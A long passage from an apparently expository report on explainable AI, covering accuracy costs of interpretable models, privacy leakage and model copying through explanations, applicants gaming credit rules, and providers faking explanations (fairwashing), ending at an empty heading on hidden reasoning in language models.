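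Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, had no such stake in interpretable models and found what they call "a real accuracy cost". They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900, which means the additive model ranked 10 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.3 for the opaque model. That difference would probably be noticeable to a bank with a million borrowers, though it might be too small for a hospital ward to notice.

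Billa and colleagues, by contrast, report that a systematic comparison by Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the trade-off for additive models. Their own benchmark compared interpretable methods only with one another, not with opaque ones. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines (a modern kind of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's properties did little to predict which would do best. A study that tests only one interpretable method, such as a plain decision tree, can therefore report a trade-off that another method would have avoided.

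More complex models are not reliably more accurate on tabular data, even among opaque models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that combinations of decision trees generally outperform deep neural networks on such data, and that additive models remain competitive with the networks, particularly on small datasets. The evidence supports a rule that lenders fit a good interpretable model first, then measure how much accuracy an opaque one would add before deciding to use it. It does not show that an interpretable model will match the best opaque one on every tabular dataset.

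### Images and text

A serious objection to this evidence is that it comes from tables whose columns people had already made meaningful. A credit file, for example, lists the number of missed payments because people decided that missed payments matter. In a photograph, no single pixel is evidence of anything, so the model has to construct its own features, which deep networks do well and short formulas cannot do.

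Rudin's claim is about structured data with meaningful features, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. For images, Rudin makes the more modest claim that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

One way to make a neural network more interpretable is to use a concept bottleneck. The network first converts the input into a list of concepts that people can name, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone, usually by a weighted sum. A lender that receives applications as letters might choose concepts such as "steady income" and "mentions arrears". Staff could then see which concepts led to a refusal and correct any that the network got wrong, but they still couldn't see how it derived the concepts from the letter.

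Concept bottleneck models often predict less accurately than opaque ones, as *Chat-CBM* (2025) acknowledges. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bottleneck can discard useful information that no concept covers. If a letter says that the applicant starts a better job next month, but no concept describes future income, the prediction cannot take the new job into account. Designers can recover accuracy by adding a side channel that carries the missing information past the concepts, but part of the prediction then no longer depends on named concepts.

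Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, measured how much accuracy an interpretable model lost on four text-classification tasks. They asked ChatGPT for a few hundred relevant concepts per task, used another program to score how well each text matched each concept, and trained a language model to predict those scores. A weighted sum of the predicted scores then gave the answer. They compared this model with an opaque one, RoBERTa, an older language model fine-tuned on the same tasks.

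| Task | Opaque model | Concept bottleneck | Concept bottleneck with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction nearly closes the accuracy gap, and the interpretable model is more accurate on two tasks. But the correction uses the training labels. ChatGPT produced each concept for a particular class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero for any training text from a different class. If "slow service" is a concept for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about slow service trains the model to treat slow service as absent. The concept partly becomes a signal for "negative review", and some of the recovered accuracy may come from this change of meaning. Sun and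 colleagues did ask people whether the texts that most strongly activated a concept matched its name, and their model scored well. But these texts are the least likely to reveal the problem, because a review that activates "slow service" most strongly will usually be negative and mention slow service.

On text classification, a strict bottleneck lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points, and it is unclear how much of that loss is recoverable without making the concepts represent their labels less faithfully.

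### Language models with fewer connections

Generating text is harder than classifying it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models. Several groups have since trained language models that are at least easier to interpret than ordinary ones.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a person can trace them. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary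 models with the same overall loss (the error at predicting the next token).

These circuits were accurate enough for researchers to predict a model's mistakes. One model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that researchers can learn something about dense models from small sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

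Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, partly because today's chips are built for dense arithmetic. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best systems. They hope to scale the method to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, or to apply it to one narrow behaviour, such as deception, in a larger model.

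Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, reduced the penalty by making the activations sparse instead of the weights. Each layer of their ParityTransformer represents the model's current state using a few patterns from a long, fixed list, and all later computation works from that representation. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is part of the model, so researchers know that the model uses the patterns they find. The computer calculates each pattern from its number in the list when needed, which avoids storing and loading millions of patterns.

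Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar capability. They trained theirs on 20 billion tokens, while the dense model reached nearly the same loss after 3 billion. On tests of how easily people can detect and control concepts in the model, the ParityTransformer did as well as or better than a dense model with a sparse autoencoder added after training.

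Both experiments compare the cost of reaching a given level of ability, so they do not show a limit on how capable interpretable language models can become. But if interpretability makes training ten times as expensive, a developer with a fixed budget gets a model only as capable as an ordinary one trained for a tenth of the money.

### A language model built around concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, claim a much smaller loss of accuracy for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They put a concept layer between the main network and the final step that chooses words. The layer represents the network's state as a sum of three parts: a selection from more than 33,000 named concepts, a selection from a larger set of concepts that the model forms during training, and a remainder. Because the final step is linear, the score of each possible word is exactly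 the sum of contributions from these parts.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, the researchers trained pairs of smaller models, one with the layer and one without, on the same data and with amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. The layer slightly changed how quickly the models improved with scale, and the performance penalty did not grow. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

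These paired runs are the best evidence that a model can be made interpretable with little loss of accuracy, but they all used models much smaller than Steerling-8B. The researchers compared the full-size model with open models from other developers.

| | Steerling-8B | Open models of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Average on seven benchmarks, base model | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| Average on six benchmarks, after training to follow instructions | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

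It is unclear how much of the gap is due to interpretability. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, which should explain part of Steerling-8B's lower scores. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of its weaknesses to ordinary mistakes, such as including too little mathematics and code in the training data. But the gap widens after instruction training, where three of the five other models score above 50. Isolating the concept layer's effect on accuracy would require a version of Steerling-8B trained in the same way without that layer.

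The loss in performance is small, but the model is only partly interpretable. A person can see which concepts favoured a word, but not how the main network identified those concepts. Some of the concepts have no human-given name. A remainder that nobody can interpret accounts for about 12% of the total contributions in the base model. The researchers tried leaving it out, but the model lost too much capability, so they kept it and the last step is not fully interpretable.

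In the three projects, models that expose more of their workings need more computing. Sparse weights expose individual connections and take at least a hundred times as much computing. Sparse activations expose the state of each layer and take about ten times as much. A concept layer exposes only the final step and takes little extra computing. Nobody has yet trained a language model that is readable throughout without a large increase in computing. The largest of these models is also far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

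### Moving the error into the explanation

A lender that uses post-hoc explanation can keep its opaque model without losing accuracy, but the explanations may be unfaithful to how the model makes its predictions.

Selbæk and Hammer propose measuring how much an explanation leaves out by adding up the effects it assigns to each feature and checking how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new cases. One method they test is partial dependence, which calculates a feature's effect by setting that feature to each of its values in turn and averaging the model's predictions, with the other features left as they are in the data. They prove that if the features are independent, the sum of these effects is the best possible additive summary of the model, so whatever it misses is due to interactions between features.

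On the loan model, partial dependence assigns an effect of 0.4 to income and 0.4 to arrears. Adding these effects gives scores of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the same as the best additive model. If the lender makes decisions with this additive formula, its predictions have an extra average squared error of 0.01, but the explanation is exact. If it keeps the full model and uses the formula only as an explanation, its predictions are as good as they can be, but the explanation differs from the model by the same average squared error of 0.01. For example, the full model would give an applicant with sufficient income and some arrears a score of 0.3, while the explanation would imply 0.4.

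The better choice depends on how the lender uses the score. If it only approves or refuses loans, it should use the simple formula, because the decisions are the same and the explanation is exact. If it also uses the score to set interest rates, the simple formula would produce the wrong rate for some applicants.

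## What explanations reveal about people in the training data

An explanation can leak personal data because it is an extra output from a model fitted to people's records. Suppose the lender built its two-feature model from 40 past loans, ten for each combination of income and arrears, and each score is the share of those ten borrowers who repaid. One of the ten with low income and arrears repaid, which gives the score of 0.1, and nine of the ten with sufficient income and no arrears repaid, which gives 0.9.

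A refused applicant who sees only the score of 0.1 learns something about the first group. An applicant who also sees the Shapley values, 0.4 for income and 0.4 for arrears, can add them to 0.1 to get the reference applicant's score of 0.9. Anyone who has that score and already knows that nine borrowers in the reference applicant's group repaid can conclude that the tenth defaulted.

### How membership inference works

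Larger models mix many records together, so an attacker can draw only probable conclusions from what they leak. Researchers usually measure this leakage by membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a person's record tries to work out from the model's outputs whether that record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if a clinic trained the model only on patients with a particular disease.

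Most attacks exploit overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training records more closely than new ones. Attackers often train "shadow models", imitations of the target model, on records they have chosen. They compare the shadow models' outputs for records that were and weren't used in training, then look for the same difference in the target's outputs.

Explanations can reveal in several ways whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the boundary between decisions away from the training records, so small changes to a training record's features affect the output less, and its gradients are smaller. Its nearest counterfactual, the closest input that would get a different decision, also tends to be further away. Example-based explanations directly show the training records that most influenced a decision.

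### Attributions and examples

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first systematic study of whether explanations reveal which records were in a model's training data. Half of the records tested were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The main attack classified a record as training data if its gradient varied little from feature to feature.

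| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Better than guessing |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Better than guessing |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
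| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The models trained on diabetes and census income data barely overfitted, and attacks that used their predictions also failed. The models trained on photographs overfitted badly, but their gradients varied too much between images to be useful to an attacker.

Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. The LIME result is weak evidence, because the method is slow and the researchers tested it only on small models. In the same small test, the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data, where it had worked before.

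Attackers who combined explanations with predictions did no better than those who used the strongest single source. The gradients therefore added nothing for an attacker who already had a better signal, such as the model's error on each record. They matter more when a service returns only a decision and an explanation.

Example-based explanations leaked far more. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 records and asked which five records most influenced each prediction. The five included the person's own record for 63% of the diabetes patients and 21% of the people in the census data. They also included it for every child under ten, a group that made up 0.2% of the patients. Unusual records tend to influence a model more, so these explanations can expose minorities more than others. But the figure was only 1% for people under 20 in the census data.

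### Counterfactuals

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, gave the attacker a single counterfactual for each person. Their stronger attack compares the person's distance to that counterfactual with distances from shadow models. The table shows the share of people in the training data that this attack identified when it wrongly classified 1% of non-members as members, a share that would be 1% with random guessing.

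| Data | Gradient search | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Census incomes | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
| Diabetes patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | Found no counterfactuals |

The columns show three ways of searching for a counterfactual. The generative model builds counterfactuals that resemble real records, and these tend to be close to records it was trained on. With this method, members were nearer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs, so the attack had to reverse its rule and treat nearness as a sign of membership.

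Even the highest figure, 5.13%, gives an attacker limited certainty. When the attack labels a candidate a member, it would be correct about 84% of the time if half of the candidates were members, but only about 21% of the time if one in twenty were.

The risk may be greater for data with many features. These tables each had fewer than 50 features, and the attack worked better when Pawelczyk and colleagues added features in experiments on artificial data.

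### How much explanations add to predictions

A model's predictions can reveal membership without any explanation, so the success of an attack that uses explanations doesn't show what the explanations contributed. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), review 25 studies of privacy attacks, nine of them on membership inference. They propose measuring

added leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone

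while keeping the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries the same. Few of the studies isolate this difference.

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack tested on recordings of brain activity. The attack was right 58% of the time when it used predictions alone and 77% of the time when it also used counterfactual explanations.

The strongest results are harder to attribute to explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack by Liu and colleagues identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images in a photograph collection while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the other images. That is 22 to 37 times better than guessing. The attack used explanations, including LIME and SmoothGrad, to decide which parts of an image to alter, then recorded how the model's confidence fell. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks,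 so much of the gain came from running the model on many altered images.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on images and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. Its first attack, which took members (images used in training) and non-members from the same collection, identified at most 0.52% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The headline figures come from an attack that learned from non-members of a different kind, so it may partly have detected unfamiliar images instead of membership.

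The added risk therefore seems small for models that barely overfit, such as those that predict income from census data, and for services that already publish detailed predictions. It is large when explanations show training records. LIME and SmoothGrad resisted simple attacks, but better attacks might still succeed. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no family of explanations is unsafe in every case.

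### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what is published. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a procedure that publishes a result with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the maximum factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

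Pawelczyk and colleagues turn this into a bound on membership inference. If the procedure that produces counterfactuals is ε-differentially private, an attacker's success rate, averaged over members and non-members, is at most

1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

This is 55% at ε = 0.1 and 82% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is practically 100%.

One way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, must be

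scale = largest total change that one record can cause / ε

In the loan example, if one past borrower had defaulted instead of repaying, one of the four scores would be 0.1 lower. Each Shapley value would then change by 0.05, or 0.1 in total. At ε = 1, the lender needs noise of scale 0.1 to hide whether any one borrower repaid. An attribution of 0.4 is still readable, because the noise reverses its sign less than 1% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 1.0, and the noise reverses the sign about a third of the time.

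These figures depend on the lender having only ten past loans of each kind. With a thousand of each, one borrower could change the attributions by only 0.001 in total, and even at ε = 0.1 the noise would have a scale of 0.01. Strong protection therefore distorts the attributions much less when the groups are large. For a neural network, it is usually hard to prove such a tight limit on the effect of one record, so the noise may have to be much larger.

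More queries also weaken the guarantee, because the factors in the definition multiply. Ten separately randomised explanations at ε = 0.1 have a combined guarantee of ε = 1, and a recipient can average them to remove some of the noise.

### Noise in training or in the explanation

Developers can add the noise during training instead. The usual method limits how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adds noise to the combined change. Patel and colleagues, as summarised by Oksuz and colleagues, point out that any explanation computed only from such a model has the same privacy guarantee. The developer can then give any number of explanations without weakening it.

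The guarantee of differential privacy does not cover an explanation method that uses the original records, as SHAP may do for its reference set. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained models with differential privacy, but their counterfactual generator used the training dataset, which may be part of the reason counterfactuals still helped the attacker. At ε = 3, the attack's accuracy rose from 27% without counterfactuals to 79% with them. This overstates how much the counterfactuals helped, because an attacker with 27% accuracy could reach 73% by reversing every answer.

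Adding noise during training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In the same study, the accuracy of a model of brain activity fell from 96% to 82% at ε = 1 and to 90% at ε = 10. The accuracy of a model that located people indoors from Wi-Fi signals fell from 100% to 40% at ε = 1 and to 86% at ε = 10. The counterfactuals for the brain data stayed about as close to the original cases as they were without noise, but this does not mean they were still useful, since an explanation can accurately describe a bad model.

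Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared noise in training with noise on attributions. Their privately trained models were so inaccurate that the comparison reveals little about useful ones:

| Data | Ordinary training | Private training, ε about 1 | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
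| Census incomes | 84.6% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Credit defaults | 75.1% | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| Rearrests | 75.8% | 63.3% | 63.5% |
| Diabetes patients | 56.5% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

This study also tested a different attack, which used the attributions explaining a model's decision about a person to infer a sensitive fact about them, such as sex or race. Adding noise during training reduced the attack's success in only 44% of cases, while adding noise to the attributions reduced it in all but nine of 128 tests, often to a level close to guessing.

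This is expected, because private training protects the people in the training data, not the person who receives the explanation. In the earlier model, which adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of income, a SHAP attribution of −0.05 shows that the applicant earns £5,000 less than average, whether or not their record was in the training data.

Adding noise to an explanation doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the effect on the explanation is harder to judge. Allana and colleagues found that faithfulness scores mostly stayed close to their original values. If the noise was strong enough to hide a person's sex or race, the scores probably didn't reflect damage that a reader would notice.

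To reduce what explanations leak about the training data, Ben Hmida and colleagues limited extreme attributions, removed weak ones and added noise, or adjusted the explanation method's settings. They report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. But they measured usefulness by how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly, and even an unfaithful explanation can be stable. Their defences also have no mathematical guarantee, so a different attack might succeed.

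To protect people in the training data, it is better to add noise during training than to add it to the explanations, provided the model remains accurate enough to use. Noise added during training protects predictions as well as explanations, and the privacy guarantee does not weaken with each query. Protecting the person a decision is about requires either adding noise to the explanation itself or controlling who can see it.

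### Explanations as an aid to privacy

Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations can also help privacy by making people more aware of how systems use their data and by helping regulators check compliance. For example, a loan applicant who is told that arrears counted against them learns that the lender holds a record of arrears. The applicant can then check the record or object to its use.

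This benefit is limited. A short list of reasons leaves out most of the data a system uses, and a lender may have collected a fact even if its attribution is zero. A list of the data the lender holds would be more complete and would not require explaining the model.

Explanations may be more useful to auditors. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from attributions, even when the model had not received that information, because other features were related to it. An attacker could use this method to expose someone's race or sex, but an auditor could use it to show that the remaining inputs still carried information about race after race itself was removed.

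Interpretable models can offer a more direct benefit by reducing the amount of data an organisation needs. A court that replaced COMPAS with the three-rule list described earlier could stop collecting more than a hundred details about each defendant for the score. None of this evidence shows whether explanations have improved anyone's privacy in practice.

### A conflict of principle or of circumstances

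Shokri and colleagues give a reason to think that explanation and privacy conflict in principle. If a model has memorised its training records, a faithful explanation should reflect that, so an explanation that reveals nothing about which records were in the training data may be a poor one. They suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad resisted their attacks because these methods rely on altered inputs that are unlike the training data, and the model may behave arbitrarily on such inputs.

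The argument applies only to models that have memorised individual records. A faithful explanation of a model that has learned only general patterns reveals little about any one person. Some conflict remains even then, because an explanation with ε = 0 could not depend on the records at all, and so could not explain a model learned from them. But in the loan example with a thousand past loans of each kind, the leak is so small that a little noise can hide it.

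In practice, how much explanations conflict with privacy depends on how detailed they are and who can request them. A notice that names two of ten possible reasons can take only 45 forms, while the gradient for a small photograph contains thousands of numbers. An applicant who receives one such notice about their own loan learns very little about other borrowers, but a stranger with unlimited access to exact attributions for any record may learn much more, especially about people whose records are unusual.

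## What explanations reveal to attackers, and how they can be faked

Discussions of explanations and security often conflate three problems. A competitor can query a lender's model thousands of times and use the explanations to copy the model, rather than to recover borrowers' records. An applicant can use explanations to look creditworthy without becoming so. A lender can fake or selectively present explanations to hide what its model does. Secrecy makes copying and gaming harder but faking easier, so no single disclosure rule deals with all three.

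### Copying a model from its explanations

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The simplest target is a linear model with d features:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

To copy a linear model with d features, an attacker must find its d weights and the constant b. If the lender returns only scores, this takes d + 1 queries, because each query gives one equation. A model with 20 features therefore takes 21 queries. If the lender also returns the gradient, one query is enough, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. Subtracting the weighted features from the score then gives b.

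An attacker can also recover every weight from two exact SHAP explanations, as long as the two applicants differ in every feature. Suppose SHAP attributes −0.05 to an income of £20,000 and 0.05 to an income of £30,000. The attribution rises by 0.10 over £10,000, so the model adds 0.01 for every £1,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the average income to work this out.

Attackers can already copy models without explanations, so explanations make an existing attack cheaper. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained their own models on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, then copied them by sending queries. Copying a model of census incomes on Amazon took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries,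 this would have cost about 75 cents. Returning only decisions, without scores, made some attacks up to 100 times more expensive but did not stop them.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, measured how many fewer queries an attacker needs to copy a neural network when given gradients. They first proved that, for networks with one hidden layer in which each unit is either on or off for a given input, the number of queries depends on the number of units but not on the number of features. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches, and the jump at that point reveals the unit's weights, apart from their sign. An attacker can search for these jumps one at a time and then use the model's output scores to determine the signs.

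They also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients as well as their predictions:

| Network copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation methods do, gave practically no protection. Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack on a photograph classifier. With gradients, the attack needed 2.5 million queries to reach the accuracy that took 20 million without them. They caution that this does not make every service that returns gradients easy to copy.

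### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A counterfactual shows the attacker a point on the other side of the line between refusal and approval. In the two-feature loan model, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is enough to reveal all four decisions.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies of three neural networks that predicted income, rearrest and credit card default. The copies agreed with the originals on about 90% or more of new cases with 250 queries, and on 92% to 99% with 1,000. Copies that used 1,192 to 8,059 predictions and no counterfactuals did worse, but this comparison overstates the benefit of counterfactuals, because those for income and credit default had probably learned very little. They were right 76.1% and 77.9% of the time, almost exactly what a model scores by giving everyone the more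 common answer.

The attackers in these tests also knew what typical records looked like. When they had to make up random records for the income model, agreement after 1,000 queries was only 84% to 86%, not far above the weak copy's 81%.

An attacker can copy a model exactly if its explanation service is strong enough. The attack in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) starts with a case in the middle of the range of possible inputs and requests its nearest counterfactual. This shows where a decision tree divides the cases, for example at an income of £34,000. The attack then repeats this on each side of the line until no region contains a counterfactual, so everyone in a region gets the same decision. On decision trees, it took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact method, and it also works on random forests.

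The attack makes the strong assumption that the service will return the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker names. In the worst case, the number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features the tree uses. But the guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest also keeps counterfactuals informative about unrestricted trees, so the lender cannot drop that guarantee without making its explanations worse.

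Protecting the model can conflict with protecting the people in its training data. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), copies of a home-equity credit model made with 100 queries agreed with the original in 91% to 95% of test cases for five methods of generating counterfactuals. When the counterfactuals came from a generative model called C-CHVAE, agreement was only 77% to 80%. On home-equity data, C-CHVAE had also produced the highest rate of membership inference in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

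Differential privacy is poorly suited to stopping attackers from copying a model. A rule learned from thousands of borrowers barely depends on any one of them, and an attacker can still copy it. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, added noise when training the model, the counterfactual generator or both. On data that sorted houses into cheaper and more expensive halves, an attacker with 1,000 queries built a copy that agreed with the model 80% of the time with no noise and 72% with the strongest noise in the generator. That noise also made the counterfactuals nearly useless, since following one raised the model's probability of the desired result by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.488 without noise. Adding noise to the model lowered its accuracy, from 94% to 85% on recordings of brain activity.

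Providers can also watch for suspicious queries, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack needs few queries, can send them all at once and can spread them over several accounts, so it looks like ordinary use. A lender that explains decisions only to real applicants is better protected, because an attacker must submit an application for each query.

### Learning the rule and gaming it

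Even a lender with no competitors might want to keep its model secret. A credit score relies on facts that are easy to measure and tend to go with repayment. Applicants who know which facts count can change them without becoming more likely to repay, and the score then predicts repayment less well. Milli and colleagues give this as one of the valid reasons for secrecy.

Suppose again that the loan model's score is the true probability of repayment and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. An applicant with sufficient income and some arrears has a 30% chance of repaying. The day before applying, the applicant borrows from a cousin to clear the arrears. The score rises to 0.9, but the chance of repayment is still 30%. If everyone in this group does the same, they make up half of the approved applicants, and the share who repay falls from 90% to 60%.

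The problem with this argument is that honest improvement looks the same at first. Another applicant clears the arrears by spending less each month, and is now as likely to repay as anyone else with a clean record. On the day of application, the lender's database shows the same two facts for both people, and the lender can tell them apart only by their later repayments. If half of the group improves honestly and half borrows from cousins, 75% of approved applicants repay. A lender that hides its rule to stop the borrowing also stops the improvement that counterfactual explanations are supposed to encourage.

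How well secrecy protects a model therefore depends largely on how easily applicants can fake the features it uses. An applicant can't easily raise a verified income without earning more, but can easily add a favourable phrase to an application letter. Secrecy is a fragile defence for a model that relies on easily faked facts, because an attacker with a copy of the model can search it for weak points at leisure. Tramèr and colleagues list evasion among the motives for copying a model. The secrecy mostly disadvantages ordinary applicants, who cannot search for weak points this way.

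Secrecy is easier to justify in spam and fraud detection, where the people trying to change the result rarely have an honest way to do so. If spammers learn which words a filter flags, for example, they can avoid those words and keep sending spam.

The argument that explanations help people game AI systems is stronger than the evidence for it. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, describe a tool in which a language model rates websites' privacy policies. They warn that clearer explanations of the ratings could let companies reword their policies to score better without protecting data any better. This risk is plausible, but their study did not test it, since they studied 22 people who used the tool and not the companies it rated.

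### When the provider has something to hide

Copying and gaming are problems only if explanations are accurate. A provider with a discriminatory model has a reason to make them inaccurate.

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building models that decided real cases entirely by race or sex but applied a harmless rule to artificial ones. Slack and colleagues report that neither method flagged race or sex as important in any test case across three datasets, which covered rearrest, local crime and credit. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to make the two methods resist this trick. An examiner with real records could catch such a model without either method by comparing its decisions for different groups.

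A provider can also fake the explanation without changing the model. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates an opaque one and serves as its explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for and found lists of rules that closely imitated an unfair model while treating groups more equally.

For example, suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. A surrogate model copies every decision except that it approves 50 of the women the lender's model refused. The two models agree on 95% of decisions, but the surrogate approves 60% of each group, which hides the original model's 10-point gap between men and women.

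One way to detect this is to compare the surrogate's accuracy across groups. Here it is 100% for men and 90% for women. But any imperfect surrogate fits some groups better than others, so a gap doesn't prove fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no known check eliminates fairwashing in general. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes work in which a provider instead justifies its model by showing a carefully biased sample of the training data.

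Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found in a study, *How do I fool you?*, that misleading explanations could lead domain experts to trust a problematic model.

A provider often has no need to fake an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish settings where everyone has the same goal from those where the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. Engineers debugging a model want the most revealing explanation, while a bank that has refused a loan and might have to defend the refusal wants the one that is hardest to contest.

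The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it can defend each choice as reasonable. In the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant, so a bank could pick one that doesn't mention anything embarrassing. On diabetes data, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even where the predictions matched. A bank could therefore choose between two equally accurate models based on their explanations.

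The bank may also face few consequences for giving a false explanation. People who deal with each other repeatedly lose trust in someone who gives bad explanations, but a loan applicant may get only one explanation and have no way to test it.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is convincing for discrimination between groups, which a direct test can measure. Direct testing helps less with a single applicant's complaint, and the researchers leave open how much an examiner can establish by querying. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

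*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why applicants usually can't catch a dishonest lender by pooling their explanations. The paper treats a local explanation as a claim that a simple rule matches the model within some region around the applicant. Checking the claim requires other applicants from the same region, and when the model uses many features, these regions can be tiny. If each region contains one applicant in a million, a group that has collected 10,000 decisions will have nobody to compare with for about 99% of its explanations. An auditor who can submit invented applicants to the model can avoid this problem by placing them inside the region. The result does not cover SHAP, because SHAP values do not refer to a definite region.

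### Hidden reasoning in language models

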